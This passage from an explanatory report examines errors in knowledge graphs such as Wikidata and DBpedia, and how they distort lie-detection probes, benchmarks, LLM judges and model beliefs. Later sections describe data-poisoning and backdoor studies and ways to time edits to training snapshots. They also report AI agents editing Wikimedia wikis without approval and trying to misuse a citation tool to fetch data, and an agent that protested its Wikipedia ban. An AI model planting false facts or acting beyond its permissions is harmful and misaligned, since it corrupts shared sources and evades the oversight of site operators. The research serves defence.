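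Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, shows how misleading this kind of ambiguity can be, using a game instead of a graph. The prompt states a secret value of 0 or 1, which the model must report truthfully to an ally and reverse for a rival. With an ally, the true value and the required answer are always the same. A probe trained only on conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals, ranking the true values almost exactly backwards. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same test, so the model had not lost the information about the true value, despite the first probe's score. The second probe also had about twice as many training examples, so separating the two labels may not explain the whole improvement.

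The equivalent test for a knowledge graph would be to train probes on statements that include known errors in the graph, with corrected labels, and then evaluate them on other errors. No published study seems to have done this.

The closest evidence comes from Slocum and colleagues, who trained probes on 200 true and false questions built from DBpedia data and applied them to models that had learned false facts from invented documents. The probes mostly classified the implanted claims as true and the real facts as false, except for the most blatant falsehoods. Their classifications therefore mostly matched what the models had learned, even though the probes' training labels came from DBpedia. The experiment did not include known DBpedia errors, so it cannot show whether probes also learn a knowledge graph's mistakes.

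Other work supports the idea that such probes may track a model's belief. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) suggests this may be why probes trained on simple true-or-false statements do worse on models' own answers. In *Not One Belief* (2026), a fixed probe's reading changed with the answer that Qwen2.5-7B kept after another user message. A probe that reads belief could help detect lies, but it would report "Linz" as true.

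*Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) also raises the possibility that a probe picks up how commonly people believe a statement. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) offers some evidence against this. It found that the internal signal for claims people believed in a past era was nearly unrelated to the signal for truth. However, models have probably learned that many of those beliefs are false, and they haven't learned this about an error that nobody has noticed.

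Even perfectly accurate labels describe the world, not what a model has learned. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) give the example "The city of Bissau is in Congo" in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*. The statement is false, but a model may have learned nothing about Bissau, and a probe with only two categories must still classify the statement as true or false. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad add a third category for statements that the model's knowledge neither supports nor contradicts.

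Some tests exclude inherited errors by design. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) discards questions that a model answers wrongly under normal conditions, because it studies whether detectors can recover knowledge the model has. This makes sense for detecting lies, but good results on the remaining questions provide no evidence about errors the model believes.

### Whether honesty requires more than sincerity

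On one view, honesty requires only that a model sincerely report what it believes. MASK takes this view and counts statements that contradict a model's beliefs as dishonest, but not the withholding of true information. This separates dishonesty from ignorance, which is useful because they need different remedies. Correcting the training data could stop a future model from learning "Linz", but it would not stop a model from lying under pressure.

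On a broader view of honesty, a model must also indicate where its claims come from and how uncertain it is. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* leans toward this view on uncertainty when it criticizes evaluations that penalize "honestly reporting confidence and uncertainty". The argument for indicating sources is that a flat assertion usually implies good grounds. If a system retrieves one unreferenced triple and the model states without a source or caveat that the composer was born in Linz, the user is likely to overestimate the evidence.

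A model answering from memory usually can't identify where a claim came from, and pressing it for a source may lead it to invent one. It can report its confidence, but that confidence may be misplaced if the claim is an inherited error. When the answer comes from retrieval, the model's input can include the source, so it is much more reasonable to expect the model to disclose it. If the only evidence was a single unreferenced record, leaving that out would mislead the user even if the answer was sincere.

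### Three ways to answer from a false triple

Suppose a retrieval system finds the Linz triple in Wikidata, with no reference attached. The model could assert it, attribute it or decline to answer:

| Reply | If the triple is false | If the triple is true |
|---|---|---|
| "The composer was born in Linz." | The user gets a false statement with no warning | The user gets a direct, correct answer |
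| "Wikidata gives Linz, but cites no source." | The statement about Wikidata is true, though the user may still believe Linz | The user gets the right answer and a reason to check it |
| "I don't know." | The user gets no false statement | The user loses a correct answer |

The best reply depends partly on how reliable the graph is for that kind of fact. Under the scoring rule with a threshold of 0.9, a model that flatly asserts facts from a graph that is 85% accurate would average 0.85 − 0.15 × 9 = −0.5 points, so it would do better to abstain. For the film data in *CERES*, asserting cast members (98% correct) would earn 0.8 points on average, while asserting release dates (41% correct) would lose 4.9. A model cannot work out these accuracy rates from its own confidence, but a developer who has audited the graph could supply them.

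Abstaining can make a model less honest as well as less useful. If the model consistently answers "Linz" when asked neutrally, replying "I don't know" misreports its belief, although MASK would classify the reply as evasive rather than as a lie.

When an answer rests on one retrieved record, naming the source is usually best, because the attribution stays true even if the record is wrong, and it shows the user where to check. But tests may not reward attribution. MASK's grading treats phrases such as "some people say" as giving no clear answer, and a grader might treat "Wikidata gives Linz" the same way. Attribution can also make the evidence look stronger than it is if a reply cites several websites that copied the same record.

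## Checking models against knowledge graphs that contain errors

To measure how often a language model states falsehoods, researchers need many questions with known answers. A knowledge graph can easily supply millions of them, because hiding the object of any triple turns it into a question. *Evaluating the Factuality of Large Language Models using Large-Scale Knowledge Graphs* (2024) describes a test that draws on more than 10 million facts from DBpedia. If those facts were as accurate as the DBpedia sample that people checked (85%), about 1.5 million of the test's answers would be wrong.

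### Graphs as answer keys and fact-checkers

*KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models using Wikidata as the answer key. For each question, a program picks a random entity and three of its triples, then prompts the model to write about 200 words on the entity that cover the three predicates, such as Robin Williams's occupation, place of birth and children. Software first compares the reply with the entity's Wikipedia description to check that it is about the right entity. If it is, the software checks whether the reply states each of the three facts. A model earns one point for each fact it states correctly, or one point in total if it replies that it does not know the entity.

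After an adjustment for question difficulty, GPT-5 came first with 65.6%, followed by Grok 4 with 63.7% and GPT-4.1 with 63.6%. At the fact-checking stage, 23.9% of GPT-5's facts counted as hallucinated. However, the software counts a fact as hallucinated whenever the reply doesn't include the triple's claim, even if the model simply left it out or gave a true answer that contradicts a false triple.

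Nine people judged whether replies stated the facts in the given Wikidata triples, and the software's grades matched theirs 87.7% of the time. Because they took the triples as given, this tests how well the software compares replies with the triples, not whether the triples are correct. Robertson and colleagues acknowledge that Wikidata's quality varies across topics, cultures and languages. If 90% of the triples were correct, a perfect model would appear to get at least one of three facts wrong in 27% of its replies (1 − 0.9³).

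An older test, CSQA from 2018, also takes its answers from Wikidata. It has over 200,000 questions arranged as conversations, including simple ones about facts such as the sex of the Austrian politician Wolfgang Brandstetter (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025, *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets*). Its answers are fixed, so they can go out of date, whereas KGHaluBench draws new questions from the graph for each test.

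Researchers can also use a graph to check statements that a model has already made. Mountantonakis and Tzitzikas (2023), in *Validating ChatGPT Facts through RDF Knowledge Graphs and Sentence Similarity*, collected 2,000 ChatGPT facts about Greek people, places and events. Their program looks for the same triple in a graph. If it finds none, it looks for triples with the same subject and either the same predicate or the same object, and failing that, for the most similar triple about the subject. The researchers then judged by hand whether the top three results were enough to confirm or correct each fact. Using a collection of 400 graphs, they confirmed 85.3% of ChatGPT's correct facts and found the right answer for 58.0% of its wrong ones. In one error, ChatGPT gave Georgios Papanikolaou's birth year as 1886 instead of 1883.

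A mismatch with a graph is weak evidence that a model is wrong. In 524 cases, the graphs lacked ChatGPT's exact triple but had another value for the same subject and predicate. ChatGPT was right in 254 of these cases (48%), often because its value and the graph's meant the same thing, such as "Pap test" and "Pap smear". A checker that treated every different value as false, as Google's Freebase test did, would have rejected all 254 correct answers.

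A model's agreement with a graph can also be misleading. Mountantonakis and Tzitzikas labelled a fact correct if they could verify it online, and their sources included Wikipedia, DBpedia and Wikidata. They could therefore have labelled an error that ChatGPT shared with DBpedia as correct and counted it as a successful check.

### What a wrong key does to a score

Suppose a test has 1,000 questions and its answer key is wrong on 100 of them. A model that is right 95% of the time answers 855 of the other 900 correctly. On the 100 questions with wrong keys, it gives 95 true answers, all of which the grader marks wrong. If none of its five mistakes there matches the key, the model scores 85.5%, because the grader marks 145 answers wrong when only 50 are.

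In general, if *e* is the share of wrong keys, *a* is the model's accuracy where the key is right, and *m* is the share of wrong keys that the model matches:

score = (1 − e) × a + e × m

The table applies this to three models, with 10% of the keys wrong:

| Model | Wrong keys it matches | True accuracy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right 95% of the time, never matches a wrong key | 0% | 95% | 85.5% |
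| Right on 95% of the sound keys, has learned some of the key's errors | 60% | 89.5% | 91.5% |
| Copies the source of the key | 100% | 90% | 100% |

The most accurate model ranks last, and the model that copies the answer key's source gets a perfect score despite being wrong 10% of the time.

Wrong answers in the key do not change the ranking of models if no model matches them, because they lower every score by the same proportion. The ranking becomes unreliable when some models have learned these wrong answers and others have not. A model trained on Common Corpus, which contains all of Wikidata as text, could have an unfair advantage on a test built from Wikidata.

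Even a few wrong keys can reverse the ranking of two models with similar accuracy. Suppose 2% of the keys are wrong. A model that is right 95% of the time and matches none of the wrong keys scores 93.1%. A model that is right on 94% of the questions with correct keys but matches 80% of the wrong keys scores 93.7%, although its true accuracy is at most 92.5%.

Checking only the answers the grader marked wrong would not solve this. In the example with 1,000 questions, reviewers would find 95 true answers among the accurate model's 145 apparent errors and raise its score to 95%. The copying model has no apparent errors, so it would keep its score of 100%. To find its mistakes, reviewers would also have to check a sample of the answers that matched the key.

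### Audits of question sets

Zhang and colleagues audited 16 sets of questions built on knowledge graphs. Two annotators independently reviewed each sampled question and its answer, and settled disagreements by discussion. On average, only 57% of the samples were correct. The table shows some of the results:

| Question set | Graph | Questions checked | Judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebQSP (2016) | Freebase | 100 | 52% |
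| CWQ (2018) | Freebase | 300 | 49% |
| CSQA (2018) | Wikidata | 60 | 65% |
| LC-QuAD 1.0 and 2.0 (2017 and 2019) | DBpedia and Wikidata | 60 | 38% |
| FreebaseQA (2019) | Freebase | 60 | 99% |
| GrailQA (2020) | Freebase | 60 | 30% |
| Dynamic-KGQA (2025) | YAGO | 60 | 45% |

With 60 questions, the margin of error can reach 13 points, so small differences in the table mean little. The low figures for WebQSP and CWQ matter most because about 30 systems published between 2023 and 2025 were tested on one or both.

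These are not error rates for the graphs themselves. Some answers were wrong. WebQSP gives "2005" as the place where Andy Murray started playing tennis, and it gives 1984, the year of Michael Jordan's NBA debut, as the year he returned to the league. Other answers were out of date, such as one naming Ollanta Humala as the current president of Peru. Still others were incomplete. GraphQuestions, another audited set, accepts only the lion as a supporter of the British coat of arms and omits the unicorn. The annotators also faulted questions with no single answer, such as what George Wilson does for a living, since several people and fictional characters have that name.

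STEM, the retrieval system that Yu and colleagues tested, matched the answer key on about 90% of WebQSP questions. If only 52% of the questions are sound, at least 38 points of that score came from flawed ones. Those answers weren't necessarily false, because a true answer can match an incomplete key. But STEM searches Freebase, which also supplied the key, so its score is better evidence of agreement with Freebase than of accuracy.

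Strict grading causes further errors. Many of these tests accept only the exact wording in the answer key, so "Australian dollar" is marked wrong if the key has "AUD". When Zhang and colleagues used a language model as the grader on their own new question set and let it accept equivalent answers, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 47.4% to 57.0%.

That set, KGQAGen-10k, shows that automatic construction can work much better. A language model uses a small part of Wikidata to write each question, along with an answer and a database query. A program runs the query and keeps the question only if Wikidata returns the same answer, allowing up to three attempts to repair the query. The program kept 10,787 of 15,451 questions. Annotators judged 289 out of 300 correct (96.3%, with a Wilson interval of about 94% to 98%).

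The query can be rerun as Wikidata changes, which should help with outdated answers, but the researchers acknowledge that it cannot detect a false triple. The set also starts from topics that Wikipedia's editors consider vital, so the accuracy of its answers may not carry over to obscure entities. When the researchers gave GPT-4o the triples behind each question, the model's accuracy rose from 54.2% to 84.9%. A system that finds the right part of Wikidata will therefore score well on this test, including on any questions where Wikidata is wrong.

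### What cleaning a test changes

Tests written by people also contain wrong answers. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, cleaned SimpleQA, OpenAI's widely used set of 4,326 short factual questions. They removed duplicates, balanced the topics and compared each remaining answer with its references and with the results of models that could search the web. They then dropped 145 of 1,218 questions (12%) because the sources conflicted or the question was ambiguous. They also corrected some answers and allowed a range for numbers. For example, they accepted anything from 8,199 to 8,365 for a count of 8,282 United Nations volunteers.

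The 12% probably overstates the problem in the original test. When choosing among similar questions, the researchers preferred those that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all answered wrongly. This was meant to keep the test difficult, but a question with a wrong answer key also looks difficult, because a model that gives the true answer is marked wrong.

Removing conflicts and allowing ranges raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 54.0 to 58.4 without any change to the model. The score is the harmonic mean of the model's accuracy on all questions and its accuracy on those it tried to answer. The score fell to 55.6 when the researchers removed the easiest questions to reach a final set of 1,000.

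Two pairs of models changed places between the original test and the final version:

| Model | SimpleQA | SimpleQA Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 32.3 | 28.3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 31.9 | 33.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.1 | 18.7 |
| o4-mini | 20.5 | 23.4 |

These reversals reflect the choice of questions as well as the corrected answers. Selecting questions that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had failed probably lowered the scores of the newer Claude models, which may well have similar gaps in their knowledge. GPT-4o, which was also used in the selection, lost 3.5 points. The reversals show that a ranking can depend on which questions a test's developers keep.

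Models that could search the web had near-perfect scores on the cleaned test. These scores are less impressive because the researchers had also used models with web search to decide which questions to keep and which answers to correct. If most websites had copied the same error, the search results, the answer key and the tested model's answer could all contain it.

Language models can also help find bad labels. In *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025), model judges flagged suspicious examples in fact-checking tests, and five of the researchers reviewed them by hand. They published one set with corrected labels and another containing only the ambiguous cases. Reviewing only the flagged examples makes a large audit practical, but it can miss a wrong label if the model judges make the same mistake.

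### Language models as judges of triples

If a language model could reliably tell true triples from false ones, it could audit a whole graph in place of human annotators. Marchesin and colleagues (2026) tested four models, including DeepSeek-V3, on this task. Each model saw six worked examples, then labeled triples as correct or incorrect from memory. The DBpedia sample was 47% accurate according to DeepSeek-V3's labels and 85% accurate according to the human annotations.

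Two measures explain the difference. Sensitivity is the share of true triples that the judge accepts, and specificity is the share of false triples that it rejects. If μ is the true accuracy of the graph, the judge's estimate will be:

estimate = μ × sensitivity + (1 − μ) × (1 − specificity)

On DBpedia, DeepSeek-V3 had a sensitivity of 0.52 and a specificity of 0.82, so its estimate was:

0.85 × 0.52 + 0.15 × 0.18 = 0.442 + 0.027 ≈ 0.47

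In a sample of 1,000 triples, the model would accept 442 of the 850 true ones and 27 of the 150 false ones. It would reject the other 531, including 408 true ones. A maintainer who deleted everything the model rejected would raise the graph's accuracy from 85% to 94% but lose nearly half of the true facts.

An estimate can also be nearly right by accident. Llama 3.1 8B estimated the accuracy of the NELL sports sample at 88%, close to the human figure of 91%. But it accepted 57% of the false triples, and these mistakes roughly offset the true triples it rejected.

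A statistician might try to correct the estimate by solving the formula for μ:

μ = (estimate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With DeepSeek-V3's figures for DBpedia, this recovers the correct 85%. However, a judge's sensitivity and specificity vary from one graph to another:

| DeepSeek-V3 | NELL | DBpedia | FactBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.82 | 0.52 | 0.69 |
| Specificity | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.94 |
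| Accuracy estimated by the model | 78% | 47% | 24% |
| Accuracy according to the labels | 91% | 85% | 28% |

Correcting the DBpedia estimate with the NELL figures would give an accuracy of about 25%, which is even further from the true value than the uncorrected estimate. To correct it properly, auditors would need human labels from the same graph, and they could use those labels to estimate the accuracy directly.

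DeepSeek-V3 rejected the largest share of false triples on FactBench, where most of the errors are artificial. It rejected even more, 99%, on samples from YAGO in which the researchers had swapped entities. Tests with artificial errors can therefore make a judge look better than it is at finding the errors that extractors and editors make.

The direction of the bias also varies. The language models in the 2024 DBpedia audit, which Marchesin and colleagues found about as good as low-quality human annotators, overestimated the graph's accuracy. Changing the models or prompts can evidently turn an overestimate into an underestimate.

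The four models in the 2026 study date from 2024 and early 2025. The researchers also tried GPT-4o, which did no better than DeepSeek-V3 on DBpedia. The best models of late 2026 probably know many more of the facts, so the 47% does not establish a limit on what language models can do. The researchers also gave the models no access to documents, to avoid confusing gaps in the models' knowledge with failed searches.

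### Judges that search for evidence

Letting a judge look up evidence should make it less likely to reject true triples that it can't confirm from memory. In *AgentKGV*, Heo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a small, 7-billion-parameter model to do this. The model first decides whether it can judge a triple from memory. If it can't, it turns the triple into a search query, reads the top five documents, and either gives a verdict or rewrites the query, for up to eight turns. Training gives one point for a correct verdict and subtracts a small amount for each search after the first.

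The main results are F1 scores. For false triples, F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of triples the judge labeled false that are false) and recall (the share of false triples the judge labeled false). Macro-F1 averages this score with the equivalent score for true triples.

| Method | English triples with artificial errors | Korean company graph with real errors |
|---|---|---|
| Model without search | 0.66 | 0.48 |
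| One search per triple | 0.78 | 0.39 |
| AgentKGV after training | 0.87 | 0.61 |

The English test used triples with rare predicates. To make false triples, the researchers replaced each object with a similar one, as long as the new triple was not already in their data. Some of these "false" triples could be true facts missing from the data.

On the Korean graph, which has 451 human-labelled triples, searching once gave worse results than not searching. The trained system did best overall, but its F1 for false triples was only 0.42. A program that labelled every triple false would have scored 0.40, because 114 of the triples were false. AgentKGV therefore still detects real extraction errors poorly, at least in that graph. The two tests also differ in language, subject and search software, so the type of error may not fully explain the difference in results. A much larger model with access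 to the open web might do considerably better.

### When the judge and the graph share a source

A language model judge's check of a graph is circular if both get their information from the same source, even if the judge has better knowledge and better search. DBpedia takes its facts from Wikipedia, and most language models train on Wikipedia. A judge that has learned an article's content well can detect errors that DBpedia's extractor introduced. But if the article itself was wrong, the judge may have learned the same error and will then accept the false triple.

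Suppose that 150 of 1,000 DBpedia triples are false, 100 because of extraction errors and 50 because of source errors in Wikipedia. A judge that knew everything in Wikipedia and nothing else would reject the 100 and accept the 50, so it would report an accuracy of 90% instead of 85%. If better software then eliminated the extraction errors, the judge would report 100%, even though the 50 source errors remained.

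Web search helps only if it finds independent evidence, rather than several sites that copied the same Wikipedia article.

In the 2026 study, rejected true triples were a bigger problem than shared errors. They made DeepSeek-V3's estimate of DBpedia's accuracy too low, whereas shared errors would have made it too high. The models also made largely different mistakes, which suggests that gaps in their knowledge mattered more than falsehoods they had all learned. As models come to know more, they should reject fewer true triples, and shared errors will probably make up more of their remaining mistakes. A single specificity figure doesn't show how many of the accepted falsehoods came from a shared source, so auditors would have to test the judge separately on extraction errors and source errors.

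### Letting models choose the sample

Because the models were unreliable judges, Marchesin and colleagues used them only to decide which triples people should check. Each of the four models labels every triple, and a program computes the share of models that accepted it. The program averages these shares for each entity and sorts the entities into as many as ten groups, from those the models mostly doubted to those they mostly accepted. It then draws entities from each group in proportion to the group's number of triples, and people check up to three triples per entity. The estimated accuracy of the graph is:

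μ = Σ W × p

Here W is a group's share of all triples, and *p* is the accuracy people found in that group. The models' verdicts do not appear in the formula. If the models wrongly doubt thousands of true triples, those triples go into a group that people will find mostly correct.

The method saves work when the groups differ in accuracy. Suppose a graph is 85% accurate, with 80% of its triples in a group that is 95% accurate and 20% in a group that is 45% accurate. With simple random sampling, the number of triples that people must check depends on the variance, 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.1275. With proportional sampling from each group, it depends on the average variance within the groups:

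0.8 × 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.45 × 0.55 = 0.0875

For a margin of error of 5 points, the number of triples needed falls from 196 to about 135. If the models' verdicts were no better than chance, both groups would be 85% accurate and the number would stay at 196. Poor verdicts therefore increase the number of triples needed but don't bias the result.

Marchesin and colleagues ran each audit 1,000 times on data that people had already labelled. The table compares the new method with ordinary cluster sampling, which also checks several facts about each entity:

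| Graph | Triples checked, ordinary method | Triples checked, model-guided | Saving in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| NELL | 116 | 54 | 54% |
| FactBench | 252 | 200 | 20% |
| DBpedia | 224 | 195 | 13% |

The smallest reported saving is 11%, compared with sampling that grouped DBpedia's entities by their number of triples. The models' verdicts explained only 6% of the variation in accuracy between DBpedia entities, which is why the method helped so little there. An audit of DBpedia with perfect knowledge of which entities had errors would have needed only 46 triples.

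The average estimates were 92% for NELL, 87% for DBpedia and 28% for FactBench, all within two points of the human figures. The DBpedia estimate was slightly above the human figure. This may be because sampling stops once the required margin is reached, and a sample that happens to contain few errors reaches it sooner.

Labelling the whole DBpedia sample with all four models cost about $7, while the human checks cost about $3,340, assuming three experts judge each triple. Running the large models on every triple in a graph of 20 million would be too expensive, so the researchers had them label 50,000 triples for $34 and trained small models to imitate their verdicts on the rest. This approach still saved up to about 15% of the annotation time.

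## Deliberate corruption of structured sources

Someone who wants chatbots to give a particular wrong answer can try to plant it in a source the chatbots depend on. A planted triple looks like an extraction error and reaches a model by the same routes. But the attacker chooses which fact to corrupt, when to do it and how to make the error plausible, whereas accidental errors occur wherever extractors and editors are weak.

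A graph's measured accuracy therefore indicates little about this danger. An attacker needs to change only the triple that matters, such as the maximum safe dose of a drug. In a graph with 262 million triples, this would barely change the accuracy, and an audit of 196 random triples would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of including the altered one.

Schema rules also offer less protection, because an attacker can choose a false value of a permitted type. Obscure facts are the easiest targets, because fewer people read them and fewer sources state them correctly.

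### Who can change a source

In many cases an attacker does not have to break into anything:

| Source | Who can change it | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Wikidata | Almost anyone, even without an account | Software warnings, and volunteers who mostly review edits after they appear |
| Wikipedia | Almost anyone, though bots need the community's approval | Filters, and volunteers who mostly review edits after they appear |
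| Ordinary websites | The owner and, on some pages, anyone who leaves a comment | The site's moderators, then the filters that developers apply to training text |
| A company's private graph | Its staff, and outsiders indirectly through the public sources it imports | Internal checks that companies rarely describe |
| A graph built from documents for retrieval | Anyone whose text the system collects | The extractor and any filters on the documents |

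The false date of death in Google's panel for Sam Altman shows how an outsider can affect a private graph by editing Wikipedia.

### Vandalism in Wikidata

*Vandalism Detection in Wikidata* (Heindorf, Potthast and colleagues, 2016) used about 24 million edits that people had made to Wikidata by 2014. Roughly 100,000 of them, or 0.4%, were labeled as vandalism, mainly because another editor had undone them with a tool meant for reversing vandalism. The count therefore excludes vandalism that nobody noticed, which is the most likely to reach a model.

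Their detection program had an AUROC of 0.991, compared with 0.865 for the rule-based filter that Wikidata used at the time. But vandalism is so rare that even a good detector raises many false alarms. Among a million edits, 4,000 of them vandalism, a detector that catches 90% of vandalism and wrongly flags 2% of good edits would flag 3,600 vandal edits and 19,920 good ones. Only 15% of its flags would be correct, so volunteers would still have to decide which flagged edits were vandalism.

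*Graph-Linguistic Fusion* describes a newer detector that converts every edit into text, so that one language model can score changes to triples, names and descriptions. It outperformed the system Wikidata was using. Any such detector works best on edits that resemble past vandalism, so it can miss a wrong but plausible birth year, which looks much like an honest correction.

The harm also depends on how long an edit survives and on who copies it in the meantime. Google's panel kept the false claim about Altman after a volunteer had removed it from Wikipedia. Fast review protects people who read the page, but not systems that have already copied the claim, unless they check for corrections.

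### AI agents on Wikimedia's sites

Volunteers can keep up with vandalism partly because most of it takes a person some effort, a limit that AI agents could remove. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia and Wikidata, has warned that agents might "make misleading edits at scale" (Greig 2026, *Wikimedia Foundation*).

The warning came in a statement of 5 October 2026 about agents that the foundation believes OpenAI operated. *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) quotes the foundation as saying that none of the agents' edits were on pages visible to general readers and that "almost all of them were testing edits in 'sandbox' areas", which are pages where editors can practise. News coverage made the incident sound like an attack on Wikipedia's content, as in the headline *Wikimedia Says Rogue AI Agents Abused its Platforms* (Muncaster, 2026) and Greig's report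 that the agents "attempted to edit Wikipedia pages".

The agents broke Wikipedia's rules because nobody had sought the approval that bots need. A few edits also changed the settings of a citation tool. The foundation called these edits "potentially malicious" and believes the agents were trying to use the tool to fetch data from other sites. The agents tried something similar with Etherpad, a note-taking tool that the foundation hosts, but failed. The investigation found no evidence that anyone had compromised the foundation's systems or data.

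The incident involved structured data mainly because the agents read so much of it. According to Bot Mutiny, they crawled millions of pages, mostly from Wikidata and the image collection Wikimedia Commons, and sent hundreds of thousands of queries to Wikidata's query service. This traffic "may have contributed" to a partial outage of the service in May. None of the reported activity involved planting a false fact, so the incident is evidence that agents can edit without permission, but not that they have corrupted Wikidata or Wikipedia. The foundation believes the activity came from OpenAI, which did not answer Greig's request for comment.

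Agents have done more damage elsewhere. Fortune (2026) reported that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German wiki site earlier in the year, and that OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters revealed it. On Wikipedia, editors banned an agent that had been adding to articles, according to 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles*. The agent's topics included scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems that may be more capable than their supervisors. It then published blog posts complaining about the ban, including one that said its edits had cited verifiable sources. Review worked in this case, but only after the agent had edited articles.

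### Edits timed to a snapshot

Many developers train on snapshots, which are copies of a site made on a particular date. A snapshot preserves whatever was on the page when the software copied it, including vandalism that a volunteer removed minutes later.

If a monthly snapshot copied a page at a random moment, an edit that lasted 42 minutes, as the first one about Altman did, would have about a 0.1% chance of being in it. The chance is much higher if the attacker can predict when the page will be copied, as Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*. They estimated that an attacker could potentially alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text by timing edits this way, according to the summary by Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*.

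The estimate matters less for training text today than it did in 2023. Souly and colleagues equate the 6.5% with about 0.27% of Dolma, a public training collection, which implies that Wikipedia made up around 4% of it. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents in the newer Dolma 3. Shares of text and shares of documents are not directly comparable, but the difference is large. Altering 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents would affect only about 0.004% of the documents in Dolma 3.

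A small share can still do harm, because developers may repeat Wikipedia's text during training, and an attacker may care about only one article. A developer who converts all of Wikidata into sentences, as the makers of Common Corpus did, also works from a snapshot, so a false triple only needs to be in the graph when the software makes the copy. Attacks would be harder to time if the software copied pages in an unpredictable order or used versions that had stood for several days without an editor undoing them.

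### Getting false text into training data

Most training text comes from ordinary web pages, and many of these let strangers add something. Graf and colleagues estimated how often a false comment on a random web page would end up in a training collection. It has to pass three stages:

P(included) = P(page accepts comments) × P(comment survives conversion to text) × P(page passes the filters)

They found comment sections on 3.4% of 181,857 pages from Common Crawl. When they replaced the real comments in saved copies with false ones, 71.9% survived the conversion to plain text. Only 5.5% of the resulting documents then passed the filters for format, language and quality. The result is:

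0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

About 0.13% of attempts would therefore succeed, so an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 of them into the collection, which would be a lot of work by hand but not with a program. The same analysis found that false text in web advertisements would almost never enter the collection, because the software that collects pages does not capture it.

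The researchers posted nothing on real websites, so they could not measure how many sites would have blocked or deleted the comments. Their estimate also depends on the filters used for Dolma 3, and other developers may have stricter ones. The filters they tested were not designed to detect attacks. These filters judge whole pages, so a false comment below a well-written article benefits from its quality.

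### Why a backdoor is easier than a belief

The figure of 250 comes from the best-known study of poisoned training text. Souly and colleagues, at institutions including the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic, trained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to each training set to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a certain trigger. Here, the trigger was meant to make the model produce gibberish.

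The backdoor did not work with 100 documents, but 250 were enough in models of every size, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. For simple backdoors, the study is strong evidence against researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training text, which would make large models harder to poison.

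It would be wrong to conclude that 250 documents can make any model believe any falsehood. A trigger phrase has no other meaning in the training text, so nothing in the clean documents contradicts what the poisoned ones teach. A false fact has to compete with the true one. Under the simple rule that a model gives each answer a probability equal to its share of the mentions, 250 false documents would have these effects:

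| What the attacker wants to change | Documents with the true answer | Probability of the false answer |
|---|---|---|
| The response to an unused trigger phrase | 0 | 100% |
| An obscure fact | 5 | 98% |
| A well-known fact | 10,000 | 2.4% |

This crude rule shows why the number of poisoned documents needed to plant a backdoor can stay constant, while the number needed to change a belief depends on the existing evidence. The backdoor result may still be roughly right for obscure facts, which may have only a few true mentions in trillions of tokens. Nobody has tested this directly at the scale of a commercial model.

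The behaviour also has to persist through the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Souly and colleagues did not test this for the models they trained from scratch. In a related experiment, a trigger made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text gradually weakened this backdoor.

Graf and colleagues did test it, with a target closer to a belief. They trained models on text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, and measured how often each model found a sentence more probable when it praised the favoured company. A model with no preference would score about 50%. The table gives the results for their largest model, which had 1.3 billion parameters:

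| Share of training text that was poisoned | After pretraining | After training as an assistant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.5% | 51.3% |
| 0.001% | 63.7% | 53.6% |
| 0.01% | 71.2% | 54.6% |
| 0.1% | 71.5% | 54.0% |

The smallest dose in this table was about 520,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 in the 250 backdoor documents. It moved the model's preference by 11 points, about two of which remained after assistant training. Using a hundred times as much poison moved the preference by less than eight additional points before assistant training and almost none after it.

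At the highest dose, the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect after assistant training, and the largest kept only 14%. If the trend continued, commercial models would keep very little, but that is a big extrapolation from three pairs of companies and models with at most 1.3 billion parameters. The experiment also tested a preference between two companies, which has no right answer, rather than a factual belief. Experiments that implant false facts have found more lasting effects, though with far more concentrated training. In *Layer of Truth* (2025), models further trained on only poisoned text began to change their answers after about 100,000 tokens, and the changes tended to be abrupt.

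### Medical misinformation and a graph that screens for it

Alber, Yang and colleagues tested poisoning with false claims in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (*Nature Medicine*, 2025). They replaced 0.001% of a training set's tokens with vaccine misinformation, which took about 2,000 articles. Harmful content in the model's output rose by 4.8%. This effect is modest, but the poisoned models did as well as clean ones on standard medical tests, so a developer who relied on those tests would not have noticed the poisoning.

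The team then used a biomedical knowledge graph as a defence. Their program finds medical claims in a model's output and flags any whose relationships are not in the graph. It caught 91.9% of the harmful content and had an F1 score of 85.7%, which implies a precision of about 80%, so roughly one flag in five was a false alarm. Some false alarms are unavoidable as long as the graph lacks some true facts.

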